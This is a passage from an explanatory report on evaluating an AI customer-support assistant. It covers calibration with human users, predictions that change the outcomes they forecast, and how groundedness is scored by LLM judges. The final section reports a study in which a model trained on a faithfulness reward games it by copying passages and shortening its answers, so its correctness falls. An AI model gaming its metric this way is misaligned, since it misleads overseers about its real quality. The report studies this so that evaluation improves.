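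### When a person reads the confidence

The mathematical argument assumes that the decision-maker takes the confidence at face value and knows nothing else about the case. Software that applies a hand-off rule fits this description, but a human agent who reads the assistant's draft next to its confidence does not.

Calibration can still help people. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to recognise cities from photos, first alone and then with a suggestion from an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Its advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its confidence matched its accuracy, 7.2 points when its confidence was too high and 6.5 points when it was too low. People followed the overconfident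 AI too often and the underconfident one too rarely.

Only about a quarter of the people with a miscalibrated AI noticed the problem. In a second experiment, with another 126 people, the researchers disclosed the AI's miscalibration and gave feedback on every practice task. About three quarters then recognised the miscalibration, but they also lost trust in the AI's answers and rejected more good advice, so their results didn't improve significantly. A company probably can't replace recalibration with a warning that the AI is overconfident.

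*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) looked for a relationship between ECE and the quality of people's judgements. Participants had to decide whether a model had answered a question about an image correctly, without seeing the image. They saw the question, the answer, the model's explanation and, in most groups, a score for the explanation. One score measured how many of the explanation's visual details a second model could confirm, and another measured how well the explanation ruled out the alternative answers. Showing participants the product of these two scores raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points on one set of questions and cut over-reliance, the rate of believing wrong answers, by 15.4 points.

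To isolate calibration, the researchers then showed four scores under the same label: the two original scores, their average and their product. Lower ECE went with better judgements, and differences in ECE explained about 60% of the variance in users' accuracy and in over-reliance. Each condition had 30 participants and 300 judgements per set of questions.

This is weak evidence for ECE as a release criterion, because the study compared only four scores. Four unrelated points would show a fit at least this good more than a fifth of the time. Each score's ECE also came from only 100 questions, so chance could noticeably affect it. The scores differed in discrimination as well as calibration. In a test with 500 questions from the same source, the product separated right from wrong answers best of the four but had the highest ECE, so its success with users may be due more to discrimination than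 to calibration.

Other experiments found that better calibration made little difference. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed people either a model's raw probabilities or recalibrated ones. In one task, participants saw a rain forecast and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, they played loan officers. Recalibration cut the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but it did not noticeably change people's trust in the model or the correlation between its predictions and their actions.

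A further correction, based on prospect theory, did raise the correlation. In this theory from behavioural economics, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the formula that Nizri and colleagues used, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, so their system raised high probabilities and lowered low ones to compensate. However, correlation is a poor test of calibration. If every forecast is ten points too high and people respond in proportion, removing the error changes what they do but leaves the correlation perfect. The study also had only 30 to 35 people per group, and the rain decisions had no real consequences.

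Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that exaggerating the confidence reported with advice could improve people's final answers. They collected data on how people respond to advice on four tasks, such as spotting sarcasm or dating a painting. The advice was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated. People changed their response only about half the time and ended up 74% to 77% accurate, so they would have done better by copying the advice. The researchers used these data to model how people respond, chose the change to the reported confidence that the model predicted would help most, and confirmed the benefit with new participants. The researchers say the method isn't suitable for practical use, partly because it can mislead users.

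This result and the city-photo experiment don't necessarily conflict. Exaggeration can help people who underuse good advice, but it harms those who already follow advice too readily. A company would have to find out which group its own agents belong to, which ECE doesn't measure.

People can also learn to correct for a system's miscalibration. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged over 50 rounds whether an AI was right, using only its confidence, and got feedback after every round. Their accuracy rose to between 86% and 88% whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or neither. When higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of participants never learned the pattern. The experiment made learning easy, since an ideal observer could have reached 97% from the confidence alone. Support agents get slower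 and less certain feedback, because a customer may take days to write again. They may also have to relearn when to trust the system if the company switches models.

Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee good joint decisions, because the person often knows something the AI doesn't. Suppose the assistant's drafts with confidence 0.8 are right 95% of the time when the agent finds them plausible and 50% of the time when the agent doubts them. If agents doubt a third of these drafts, 80% are right overall, so the confidence is calibrated. But 0.8 is too low for the drafts agents find plausible and too high for the ones they doubt.

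Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran an experiment in which 703 people played a card game. In each round, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three groups. In one of these, the researchers chose the visible cards so that, at any given AI confidence, people tended to be less confident of red when the pile held more red cards. Among participants whose first guess was poor, those in the other two perfectly calibrated groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in this group.

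Some of this difference may come from the cards, since the groups saw different evidence. A fairer comparison kept the misleading cards and adjusted the AI's confidence to account for people's own confidence. The adjustment improved final guesses by only about 2 points, although it removed less than half of the worst misalignment.

Some studies raise doubts about showing people an AI's confidence at all. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites earlier work in which calibrated and uncalibrated confidence scores helped users equally. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, confidence didn't strongly predict whether they switched to the AI's answer.

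*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people checked facts with an AI assistant. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict and confidence, but not when they saw only search results and quoted evidence. However, using confidence to choose between the AI's rating and the human's on each item was more accurate than using either alone. For the support company, calibration error therefore better predicts how well an automatic hand-off rule will work than how agents will respond to a confidence score on their screens.

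### When the prediction changes the outcome

Medical predictions often lead doctors to change a patient's treatment, and so the patient's outcome. Suppose a model predicts that 30% of a group of patients will have a heart attack. Their doctors prescribe a preventive drug, and only 20% have a heart attack. A calibration check after deployment would show an error of 0.10 for this group, even though the prediction led to treatment that prevented heart attacks. If the drug had made no difference, the check would have shown perfect calibration, but the patients would have been no better off.

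*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. It considers a hospital that used to treat all patients alike and now treats only those whose predicted probability of some outcome is above a threshold. If the model was calibrated on the old data, it stays calibrated after deployment only if, in every group of patients, either the treatment hasn't changed or it has no effect on the outcome. In either case, the model has not changed patients' outcomes. The proof covers a simple case in which the treatment, the outcome and the one feature that distinguishes patients are all yes-or-no, and the paper leaves more complex cases to future work.

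Poor calibration after deployment doesn't show that a model is helping, because a model that causes harm can become poorly calibrated too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a hypothetical example of patients with terminal cancer. A hospital wants to spare some of them the side effects of radiotherapy, so it gives the treatment only to those the model predicts will live longest. These are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited, and they die sooner than the model predicted.

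The gap in survival between the two groups has widened, so the model discriminates between them at least as well as before. But the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with a good prognosis. In this setting, a rise in AUROC indicates harm and a fall would indicate benefit, so a team that tracked only AUROC could mistake the harm for success.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital denies ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including many who have had stem-cell transplants. Without it, even fewer of them may survive, which makes the prediction look right. If ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive it.

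The direction of the calibration error is some evidence of whether the model helped, since patients who do better than predicted may have benefited from it. But other treatments may have changed at the same time, and comparing patients before and after deployment can't separate the two causes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which some caregivers, chosen at random, get the model and others don't. Comparing their patients' outcomes then shows whether using the model helped.

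The support assistant can avoid part of this problem if its confidence is the probability that a draft answer is correct. Handing the case to a human doesn't change whether the draft was correct, and a grader can still check it. But if the company calibrates confidence against whether cases get resolved, the hand-off changes the result. Suppose the assistant gives a group of cases a 45% chance of being resolved, and human agents take them over and resolve 95%. The assistant then looks badly underconfident because the hand-off worked. Recalibrating it on those results would raise its confidence for such cases to 95%, above the 90% threshold, and it would start to keep cases that it should hand over.

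## Measuring groundedness

Groundedness is the share of an answer's claims that the sources support. A team can measure it by checking the answer against the passages the assistant worked from, without knowing the correct answer. A fully grounded answer can therefore still be wrong, for instance if those passages are out of date.

### One answer, claim by claim

Suppose a customer writes that her headphones stopped working five weeks after delivery and asks whether she can return them. The support assistant retrieves three passages from the company's documents:

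- Passage A: Customers can return items within 30 days of delivery.
- Passage B: A 12-month warranty covers faulty electronics. We repair or replace them free of charge.
- Passage C: To send in a faulty item, print the prepaid label in your account.

It replies: "I'm sorry to hear that. The 30-day return period has ended, but our 12-month warranty covers your headphones. We will repair or replace them free of charge. You can print a prepaid label from your account, and repairs take about five working days."

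The first step is to split the reply into claims, usually with a language model. The apology states no fact, so it doesn't count. The team then matches each claim to the passages that bear on it, and a judge decides whether they support it:

| Claim | Source | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The 30-day return period has ended | Passage A and the customer's message | Yes |
| A 12-month warranty covers the headphones | Passage B | Yes |
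| Repair or replacement is free | Passage B | Yes |
| The customer can print a prepaid label from her account | Passage C | Yes |
| Repairs take about five working days | None | No |

Four of the five claims have support, so the groundedness is 0.80.

The judge has to be given the same passages as the assistant. If the company has rewritten its help pages since the reply, a judge that reads the new pages may reject claims that the old ones supported. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a related safeguard at Meta, where all judges take their evidence from a single versioned store so that two judges can't score the same conversation against different facts.

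To score a whole version of the assistant, the team can average the scores of its answers or pool all their claims. If one answer makes a single unsupported claim and another makes nine supported ones, the average score is 0.50, but 90% of the pooled claims are supported. The company's gate requires 97% of pooled claims to be supported. At that rate, about 14% of five-claim answers would contain at least one unsupported claim if the errors fell at random.

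### Choices that change the score

The reply about the headphones can score anything from 0 to 1, depending on the rule:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of claims with support | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| The same, but the passages must state the claim outright | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Share of sentences with full support | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| All or nothing: every claim must have support | 0 |
| Share of claims that no passage contradicts | 5/5 = 1.00 |

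The second rule rejects the first claim, because the judge has to infer that five weeks is longer than 30 days. The Amazon Web Services documentation page *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a Classic tier, in which reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing lower the score, and a Standard tier, which supports answers that contain them.

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that scores replies by sentence. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for systems that answer from retrieved passages.) A sentence gets credit only if the sources support all of it. In one of Google's examples, a sentence naming Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet as the stars of *Titanic* gets no credit, although Winslet was in the film. In the headphones reply, the last sentence fails because of the repair time, even though the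 part about the label is right. If the assistant had put the repair time in its own sentence, the reply would have scored 3/4 instead of 2/3, so writing style alone can change this measure.

Other tools give the whole answer one score. Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators* includes a judge that rates groundedness from 1 to 5 and a stricter check that returns only true or false. If an answer contains four correct statements and one invented repair time, the 1-to-5 rating depends on how heavily the judge weighs the error.

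Refusals need a separate rule, because an answer such as "I can't find that in our documents" makes no claims about the product. Suppose the old version refuses 100 of 1,000 questions, the new one refuses 300, and both average 0.90 on the rest. If the team leaves refusals out, both versions score 0.90. If a refusal counts as fully grounded, the old version scores 0.91 and the new one 0.93, so the new version looks better only because it answers fewer questions. If a refusal counts as zero, the scores are 0.81 and 0.63. The simplest rule is to leave refusals out and report the refusal rate next to the score.

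The team also has to choose between a small checker and a large judge. A small checker is a model built to decide whether one text follows from another. Google's service is meant to respond in under half a second, so a chatbot can check each reply before sending it. A large judge is a general-purpose model that is slower and costs more, but can follow detailed instructions, such as how to treat refusals.

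Larger general-purpose models tend to make fewer mistakes as judges. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared several judges' labels with a human annotator's on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B, a quarter of the size, disagreed on up to 29%. Each benchmark supplied only about 120 sentences, so these rates are uncertain by at least five to eight percentage points.

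### How a system without documents scored highest

Measuring groundedness by counting the claims that no passage contradicts can produce absurd results. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five ways of retrieving passages for 250 biomedical questions. GPT-4o-mini answered each question from ten retrieved passages and, as a baseline, from none, then judged its own answers.

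The five systems with retrieval scored between 0.893 and 0.902 for faithfulness, with 95% intervals of about 0.02 either way. The system without documents scored 0.978, with an interval from 0.965 to 0.990. Bal and Puhan define faithfulness as support for every claim, but they say the software they used checks whether claims contradict the context. The system without documents had no context to contradict. The prompt also told the model to reply that the evidence was insufficient when the documents fell short, and such a reply doesn't contradict the context either.

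The support company's gate stops any version that scores below 94%. With this measure, it would have stopped all five systems that used documents and released the one that had none. Under a rule that required support, factual claims made without documents would have earned no credit. A second measure, of how directly the answers addressed the question, also exposed the problem. The system without documents scored 0.287, and the others scored between 0.658 and 0.701.

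A milder form of this error could easily go unnoticed in a support assistant. If the search step fails for a tenth of the questions and the assistant answers them anyway, a groundedness score that only penalizes contradictions will probably rise. The team can test for this by removing the passages from some stored cases and scoring the new answers. If the score doesn't fall sharply, it doesn't measure whether the passages support the answers.

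Faithfulness scores also varied by less than 0.01 across the five retrieval methods, although scores for the relevance of the retrieved passages ranged from 0.671 to 0.852. Groundedness compares an answer with whatever passages the search returned, so it is a poor test of whether those passages were the right ones.

### Thresholds in the cloud providers' documentation

The thresholds that cloud providers suggest apply to single answers or claims, not to releases. Google Cloud's default of 0.6 sets how strongly a passage must support a claim before the service cites it. On Microsoft's 1-to-5 scale, a rating of 3 or higher is a pass. AWS blocks any reply that scores below a threshold, which the customer can set between 0 and 0.99. It calls 0.7 a reasonable starting point for conversational use on the Standard tier.

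These numbers measure different things. AWS describes its threshold as a required degree of confidence that a reply is grounded, so 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the claims have support. The documentation gives no test results to justify any of the numbers. In a blog post, AWS advises customers to choose a threshold based on how much inaccuracy they can tolerate, and says finance may need a high one. A higher threshold blocks more replies, so the support assistant would hand off to humans more often.

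A threshold can become wrong when the service changes. The same reply can score differently on AWS's two tiers, so AWS tells customers who switch to retest their thresholds on their own data. Customers can also switch by accident, because an update that leaves out the tier setting returns the service to Classic.

In a guide for software architects, Microsoft recommends a target range instead of a single target because a language model can give different results for the same prompt. The support company's gate already has such a range, from 94% to 97%.

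### Agreement with human raters

An LLM judge can match people's average score and still disagree with them about individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) had people and GPT-5.4 rate the groundedness of an assistant's answers to questions about university policy, on a scale from 0 to 2. The averages were almost the same, 1.632 for people and 1.667 for GPT-5.4, but the weighted kappa was only 0.40, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 scored some answers higher than people did and others lower, and most of these differences cancelled out in the average.

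High raw agreement can also mislead. *ragR* (2026), which presents a software package for evaluating retrieval systems, reports that its judge agreed with two human annotators on 90% to 93% of faithfulness ratings in three experiments. But if 95% of answers are grounded, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time and catches no unsupported answers. The package's judge scored between 0.885 and 0.926 on AC1, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, but the judge that passes everything would score about 0.95 in that example. The team should therefore also report how many unsupported answers the judge catches.

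A sample used to check a judge against human ratings needs enough unsupported answers. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three people rated 100 answers from a working system, giving an average faithfulness score of 4.78 out of 5. Nearly all the ratings were high, and with so little variation, the usual measure of agreement among the raters was close to zero (0.01). The judge's ranking of the answers had a correlation of 0.59 with the human ranking. For 100 answers, the 95% interval around that correlation is roughly 0.44 to 0.71.

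One solution is to plant errors. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) gives judges original material and a version altered to contain one contradiction. This shows whether a judge treats answers from its own model differently, without confusing that effect with differences in the answers' quality or difficulty.

Judges also disagree with each other. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored the faithfulness of 50 answers. Their scores had a correlation of 0.96 with each other and above 0.77 with those of a GPT-5.1 judge. The confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.63 to 0.86. On another 80 answers, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave scores within 0.10 of each other only 66% of the time. The company therefore shouldn't compare an old version's score from one judge with a new version's score from another.

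No judge is best at everything. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the bank Wells Fargo, compared ten models' ratings with human ratings. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two raters rank all the answers in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. For groundedness in retrieval systems, the best single judge was GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.63. The average of all ten judges reached 0.58. A jury that selected and weighted judges for each answer, based on their predicted reliability, reached 0.68. Each figure varied by about 0.02 over ten random splits of the data.

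The best judge depended on the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest at checking whether summaries were grounded but among the weakest at checking whether they were complete. The three judges that the researchers examined more closely all did worse on longer answers. People had rated many long answers as partly grounded, and these are harder to classify than answers that are entirely right or wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave full marks to many long answers that people had marked down.

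A metric that correlates highly with human ratings may still not help a team compare two versions of a system. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) describes a hypothetical metric that measures only question difficulty. It would correlate with human scores, because easy questions get better answers, but it would give every system the same score. Brabant's experiment at the telecoms company Orange can't rule out this effect, because all 96 answers came from one system. To check whether a judge can compare the old and new assistants, the support company needs human ratings of answers from both.

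### How a judge's errors change the pass rate

Suppose the judge gives each answer a simple pass or fail for groundedness. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of grounded answers that it passes, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of ungrounded answers that it fails. If the true share of grounded answers is p, the judge correctly passes Se × p of all answers and wrongly passes (1 − Sp) × (1 − p). The measured pass rate q is the sum:

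$$q = \mathrm{Se}\,p + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-p) = (1-\mathrm{Sp}) + (\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)\,p$$

In Schultzberg's example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The formula becomes q = 0.05 + 0.85p, so a version with 65% grounded answers gets a measured pass rate of 60.25%. Even a version whose answers were all grounded would score only 90%. The same arithmetic applies to single claims, so no version could pass the company's 97% threshold with this judge. The company would have to lower the threshold to suit the judge or correct the measured rate for the judge's errors.

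If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, it shrinks every difference between them by the same factor. A real gain of 2 percentage points appears as 1.7 points.

Luo and Gao use the same formula and call the factor Se + Sp − 1 the net detection rate. They applied it to a panel of judges that had evaluated Meta's business agents for over a year. The panel looked for conversations in which the agent could have done better with the information it had, including those with invented facts. Each component's own metrics looked acceptable, but the panel's net detection rate in the first audit was −0.022. At that rate, a real improvement of 10 points would show up as a decline of 0.2 points.

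Repeated audits and revisions raised the rate to 0.55. At that rate, the same improvement would appear as 5.5 points. Human review reached 0.611 in the final audit. A second task was to find conversations where the business had not supplied the necessary information, and on it the judges reached 0.686 and human review 0.553. Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals, so it is unclear whether either difference is more than chance.

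### When the judge treats two versions differently

Suppose 63% of the old assistant's answers are grounded and 65% of the new one's, but the judge's sensitivity is three points lower for the new version:

| Version | True pass rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 63% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 58.55% |
| New, same judge accuracy | 65% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 60.25% |
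| New, lower sensitivity | 65% | 0.87 | 0.95 | 58.30% |

The new version's true groundedness rate is 2.0 points higher, but the rate measured by the judge is 0.25 points lower. The real gain adds 0.85 × 2.0 = 1.70 points to the measured rate. However, the judge also wrongly fails an extra 3% of the new version's grounded answers, which subtracts 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points because 65% of its answers are grounded.

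Differences like this can easily arise when a company changes models. Schultzberg says one documented cause is that judges tend to prefer their own model's writing. If the new assistant writes longer answers, the judge may make more mistakes on them, as the judges in the Wells Fargo study did. If the assistant is chattier, a strict checker such as AWS's Classic tier may mark it down for its phrasing.

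Scoring more answers makes the team more likely to reject the new version, even though it is better. With 1,000 answers from each version, the difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the new version looks worse about 55% of the time. With a million answers each, the standard error falls to 0.07 points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.39 to −0.11, and the new version would almost certainly be rejected.

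If the team knows only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity differ by no more than three points between versions, a measured loss of 0.25 points could reflect anything from a real loss of 3.8 points to a real gain of 3.2. To narrow this range, people have to label a random sample of answers from each version, using the same rubric as the judge. The team can then estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each version and correct the comparison.

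The team would miss the problem if it labeled only answers from the old version, because the judge's sensitivity on those is still 0.90. It also needs large samples to detect a three-point loss. With 300 grounded answers from each version, the margin of error on the difference in sensitivity would be about five points. With 2,000 from each, it would be about two.

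## What groundedness says about correct and useful answers

Customers need an answer that is correct and solves their problem, and groundedness guarantees neither. An answer can also be correct without being grounded.

### The four combinations

Suppose the company has cut its return period from 30 days to 14 but forgotten to update one help page. The support assistant could then give any of these answers:

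| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | It quotes the warranty page, which promises 12 months, and the warranty still lasts 12 months. | It quotes the outdated page and tells a customer she has 30 days to return her headphones. |
| **Ungrounded** | The search finds nothing about pairing headphones with a phone, but the model remembers the right steps from its training. | It promises a free loan pair during repairs, which the company has never offered. |

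A groundedness gate counts the outdated return period in the assistant's favor and the correct pairing steps against it. The company may still want to discourage answers from memory, since its staff can't check them against a document and the model may be wrong about the next product. But penalizing these answers won't make the assistant more accurate if most of them are right.

Let g be the share of answers that are grounded, a the accuracy of the grounded answers and b the accuracy of the ungrounded ones. Overall accuracy is:

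$$\mathrm{accuracy} = g\,a + (1-g)\,b$$

Suppose 92% of grounded answers and 55% of ungrounded answers are correct. If the share of answers that are grounded rises from 93% to 98%, accuracy rises from 89.4% to 91.3%. But the change that raised groundedness may also have made the assistant quote passages that don't quite fit the question. If only 90% of grounded answers are now correct, accuracy is 89.3%, slightly lower than before.

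### Where groundedness tracks correctness

In many settings, grounded answers are more often correct. In *SIGIR 2025*, Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025) report on a contest in which 25 teams built systems to answer 500 questions from the same 15 million web pages. All the systems wrote their answers with the same language model. A judge scored each system's answers for correctness against reference answers, on a scale from −1 to 2, and for faithfulness to the passages the system had retrieved, on a scale from −1 to 1.

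In both sessions of the contest, the system with the highest correctness score also had the highest faithfulness score. The correlation between the two scores was about 0.5 in each session, but with only 12 or 13 systems per session, a single system can change it substantially. Without the least correct system, the correlation would be 0.26 in the first session and 0.82 in the second.

That system in the second session, AugmentRAG-TUD, was almost exactly as faithful as the winner (both 0.66), but it scored 0.53 for correctness and the winner scored 1.23. In the first session, BagBag scored −0.91 for faithfulness but still came sixth of 12 for correctness. Its team had drastically shortened the retrieved passages, which probably removed much of the text that could have supported its answers.

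The contest also favoured groundedness in a way a support desk doesn't. Software generated the questions and reference answers from the same web pages that the systems searched. If a page was out of date, so was the reference answer, and a system that quoted the page got full credit.

Access to sources helps with legal questions. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions about US law. An answer counted as correct only if it met every requirement set by practising lawyers and its citations were valid. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9% of its answers correct. Its score fell to 8.7% when it had to answer in one go without search tools, and the average drop across all 13 models was 22.5 percentage points.

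Even with the tools, more than two-thirds of the answers missed something the lawyers required. Only 4.3% met every requirement but had an invalid citation. A groundedness score covers only the claims an answer makes, so it doesn't reflect a missing exception or a statute the answer should have mentioned.

### Real sources and wrong law

Early legal AI systems invented cases. Systems that search a database first tend instead to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete, according to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026).

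*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial tools of this kind on 202 legal questions. It defined groundedness more strictly than most evaluation software does, requiring the cited source to support the claim and to be the law that applied. A ruling from the wrong court, or one that a higher court had overruled, didn't qualify even if the tool reported it faithfully.

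An answer counted as hallucinated if it was wrong or if its citations didn't support it. The legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI, the best of them, answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri law against camping on state land as valid and cited a real case that describes the law, but Missouri's supreme court had struck the law down in that case. A groundedness check given only the passage describing the law would have passed the claim.

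Magesh and colleagues also looked for the causes of the hallucinated answers, many of which had more than one:

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw |
|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% |
| The source didn't apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% |
| The tool reasoned wrongly, for example by misreading a source | 28% | 61% |

An ordinary groundedness check is best at catching answers that misread their sources, so it would probably have caught a larger share of Westlaw's hallucinations than of Lexis+ AI's.

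These tests took place in spring 2024 and, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), appear to cover older versions of the products. More recent results for a different task are no better. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the US states. Westlaw's tool for comparing state laws was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI's tool 64%, while always answering yes would have scored about 50%. STARA, a research tool built for such comparisons, scored 83%.

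Some of STARA's apparent errors were mistakes in the answer key, which government lawyers compile by hand over several months. STARA had found real legal provisions that the lawyers had missed, and its accuracy was 92% once the researchers counted these as correct. The researchers made such corrections only for STARA, so the commercial tools' true accuracy may also differ from their scores. If grounded answers look wrong, a support company should check its answer key as well as its documents.

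### Accurate citations and useful answers

People can also prefer the less grounded of two systems. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) reports human ratings of four AI search engines from early 2023, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, on 1,450 queries each. On average, the cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of the engines' sentences. Citation precision, the share of citations that support the sentence they accompany, averaged 74.5%.

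The raters also judged how helpful and informative each answer was. Across the four engines, this rating had a correlation of −0.96 with citation precision, so raters tended to find engines with more accurate citations less useful. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains this. A web page will almost always support a sentence copied from it, but the sentence may have little to do with the question.

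The correlation is based on four engines, a very small sample, although unrelated scores would produce one this strong only about 4% of the time. The raters also judged only how helpful an answer seemed, and a wrong answer can seem helpful.

*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports a similar pattern with much newer models, and also compares their answers with reference answers. Michaels and Johnson (2026) had several systems answer 47 scientific questions, each from ten supplied papers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 read the papers in full. Two other systems used a smaller model, Gemma-4-31B, with selected excerpts. One of these also removed weak excerpts before writing and unsupported citations afterwards.

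GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came closest to the reference answers in wording and meaning. A judge rated their answers the most relevant but gave them faithfulness scores of only 0.56 and 0.55. The system with the extra filtering scored 0.78 on faithfulness, but its answers were rated the least relevant of the four, partly because it declined to answer when its excerpts didn't contain the answer.

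Michaels and Johnson conclude that the two large models found the right papers but answered mostly from memory. The judge may instead have failed to recognize some legitimate conclusions the models drew from several papers, since the prompt had asked them to combine findings. The researchers didn't check the judge against human ratings. If the models did answer from memory, most of their answers are like the correct pairing steps in the support example, and a faithfulness gate would have rejected the systems with the best answers.

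### Dell's support cases

The evidence closest to the support assistant comes from Dell. In *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems*, Chhabra, Medrano and Verma (2026) compared two models, Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-120b, on real technical support cases. They evaluated 237 replies to short queries (about three words on average) and 232 replies to long queries (15 words on average). Both models used the same search system, prompts and conversation histories.

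The researchers used standard metrics to score the answers for faithfulness and relevance. They also had GPT-4 rate each reply on eight measures they had designed. These included groundedness and resolution alignment, which is whether the steps respected the constraints of the case and were likely to resolve it.

| Measure | Short: Llama | Short: gpt-oss | Long: Llama | Long: gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
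| Standard faithfulness | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Standard relevance | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Dell's groundedness | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dell's resolution alignment | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

Llama scored much higher than gpt-oss on standard faithfulness, but gpt-oss scored higher on resolution alignment for both kinds of query. A team choosing between them by faithfulness would have picked Llama, which seemed less likely to resolve cases.

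The two groundedness measures also ranked the models differently on long queries, where Dell's own measure put gpt-oss ahead. This measure counts the case details as evidence along with the retrieved passages, and it allows general advice if the reply presents it as general. A model that often draws on the customer's description or suggests routine checks would do better on it than on a score that counts only support from passages. That may explain the reversal, but the researchers didn't test it.

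Chhabra and colleagues give an example of a reply that fails even though the search worked. A help article says that a customer must install version 2.14 of some software before applying a firmware patch. The assistant finds the article but leaves out the installation step and tells the customer to apply the patch straight away. The article does recommend the patch, so a check of the reply's claims could easily pass it.

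Resolution alignment is a proxy, because the study has no record of whether the cases were resolved. In a sample of 60 replies, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on it 84% of the time. On an overall score that combined all eight measures, gpt-oss was clearly ahead for long queries (0.81 to 0.71), but its small lead for short ones could easily be due to chance. The researchers don't report a significance test for resolution alignment alone.

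GPT-4's ratings may also have affected one another, because it scored all eight measures at once. One measure was whether the retrieved passages contained enough evidence. Both models used the same search system, so their scores on this measure should have been nearly the same, but on long queries gpt-oss scored 0.74 and Llama 0.65. GPT-4 may have rated the same passages more highly when it rated the reply highly, and the same tendency could have inflated the gap in resolution alignment. The study is good evidence that a faithfulness score and a judge's rating of whether a reply helps can rank two models differently, but it can't establish which model would resolve more cases. That would require customer outcomes like those Nubank has compared with its offline scores.

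### Training a model on its faithfulness score

The models discussed so far were not specifically trained to score high on groundedness. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to do so. The reward for each answer was the share of its sentences that a small checker found supported by the passages. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and the training method, GRPO, made answers with an above-average reward more likely and the others less likely.

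They then tested one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, on a question set called ASQA. Exact match is the share of expected short answers that appear in the text. An empty sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

| Training | Faithfulness | Words copied | Answer length | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
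| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 words | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Faithfulness reward | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 words | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| Same, with a penalty for changing too much | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 words | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
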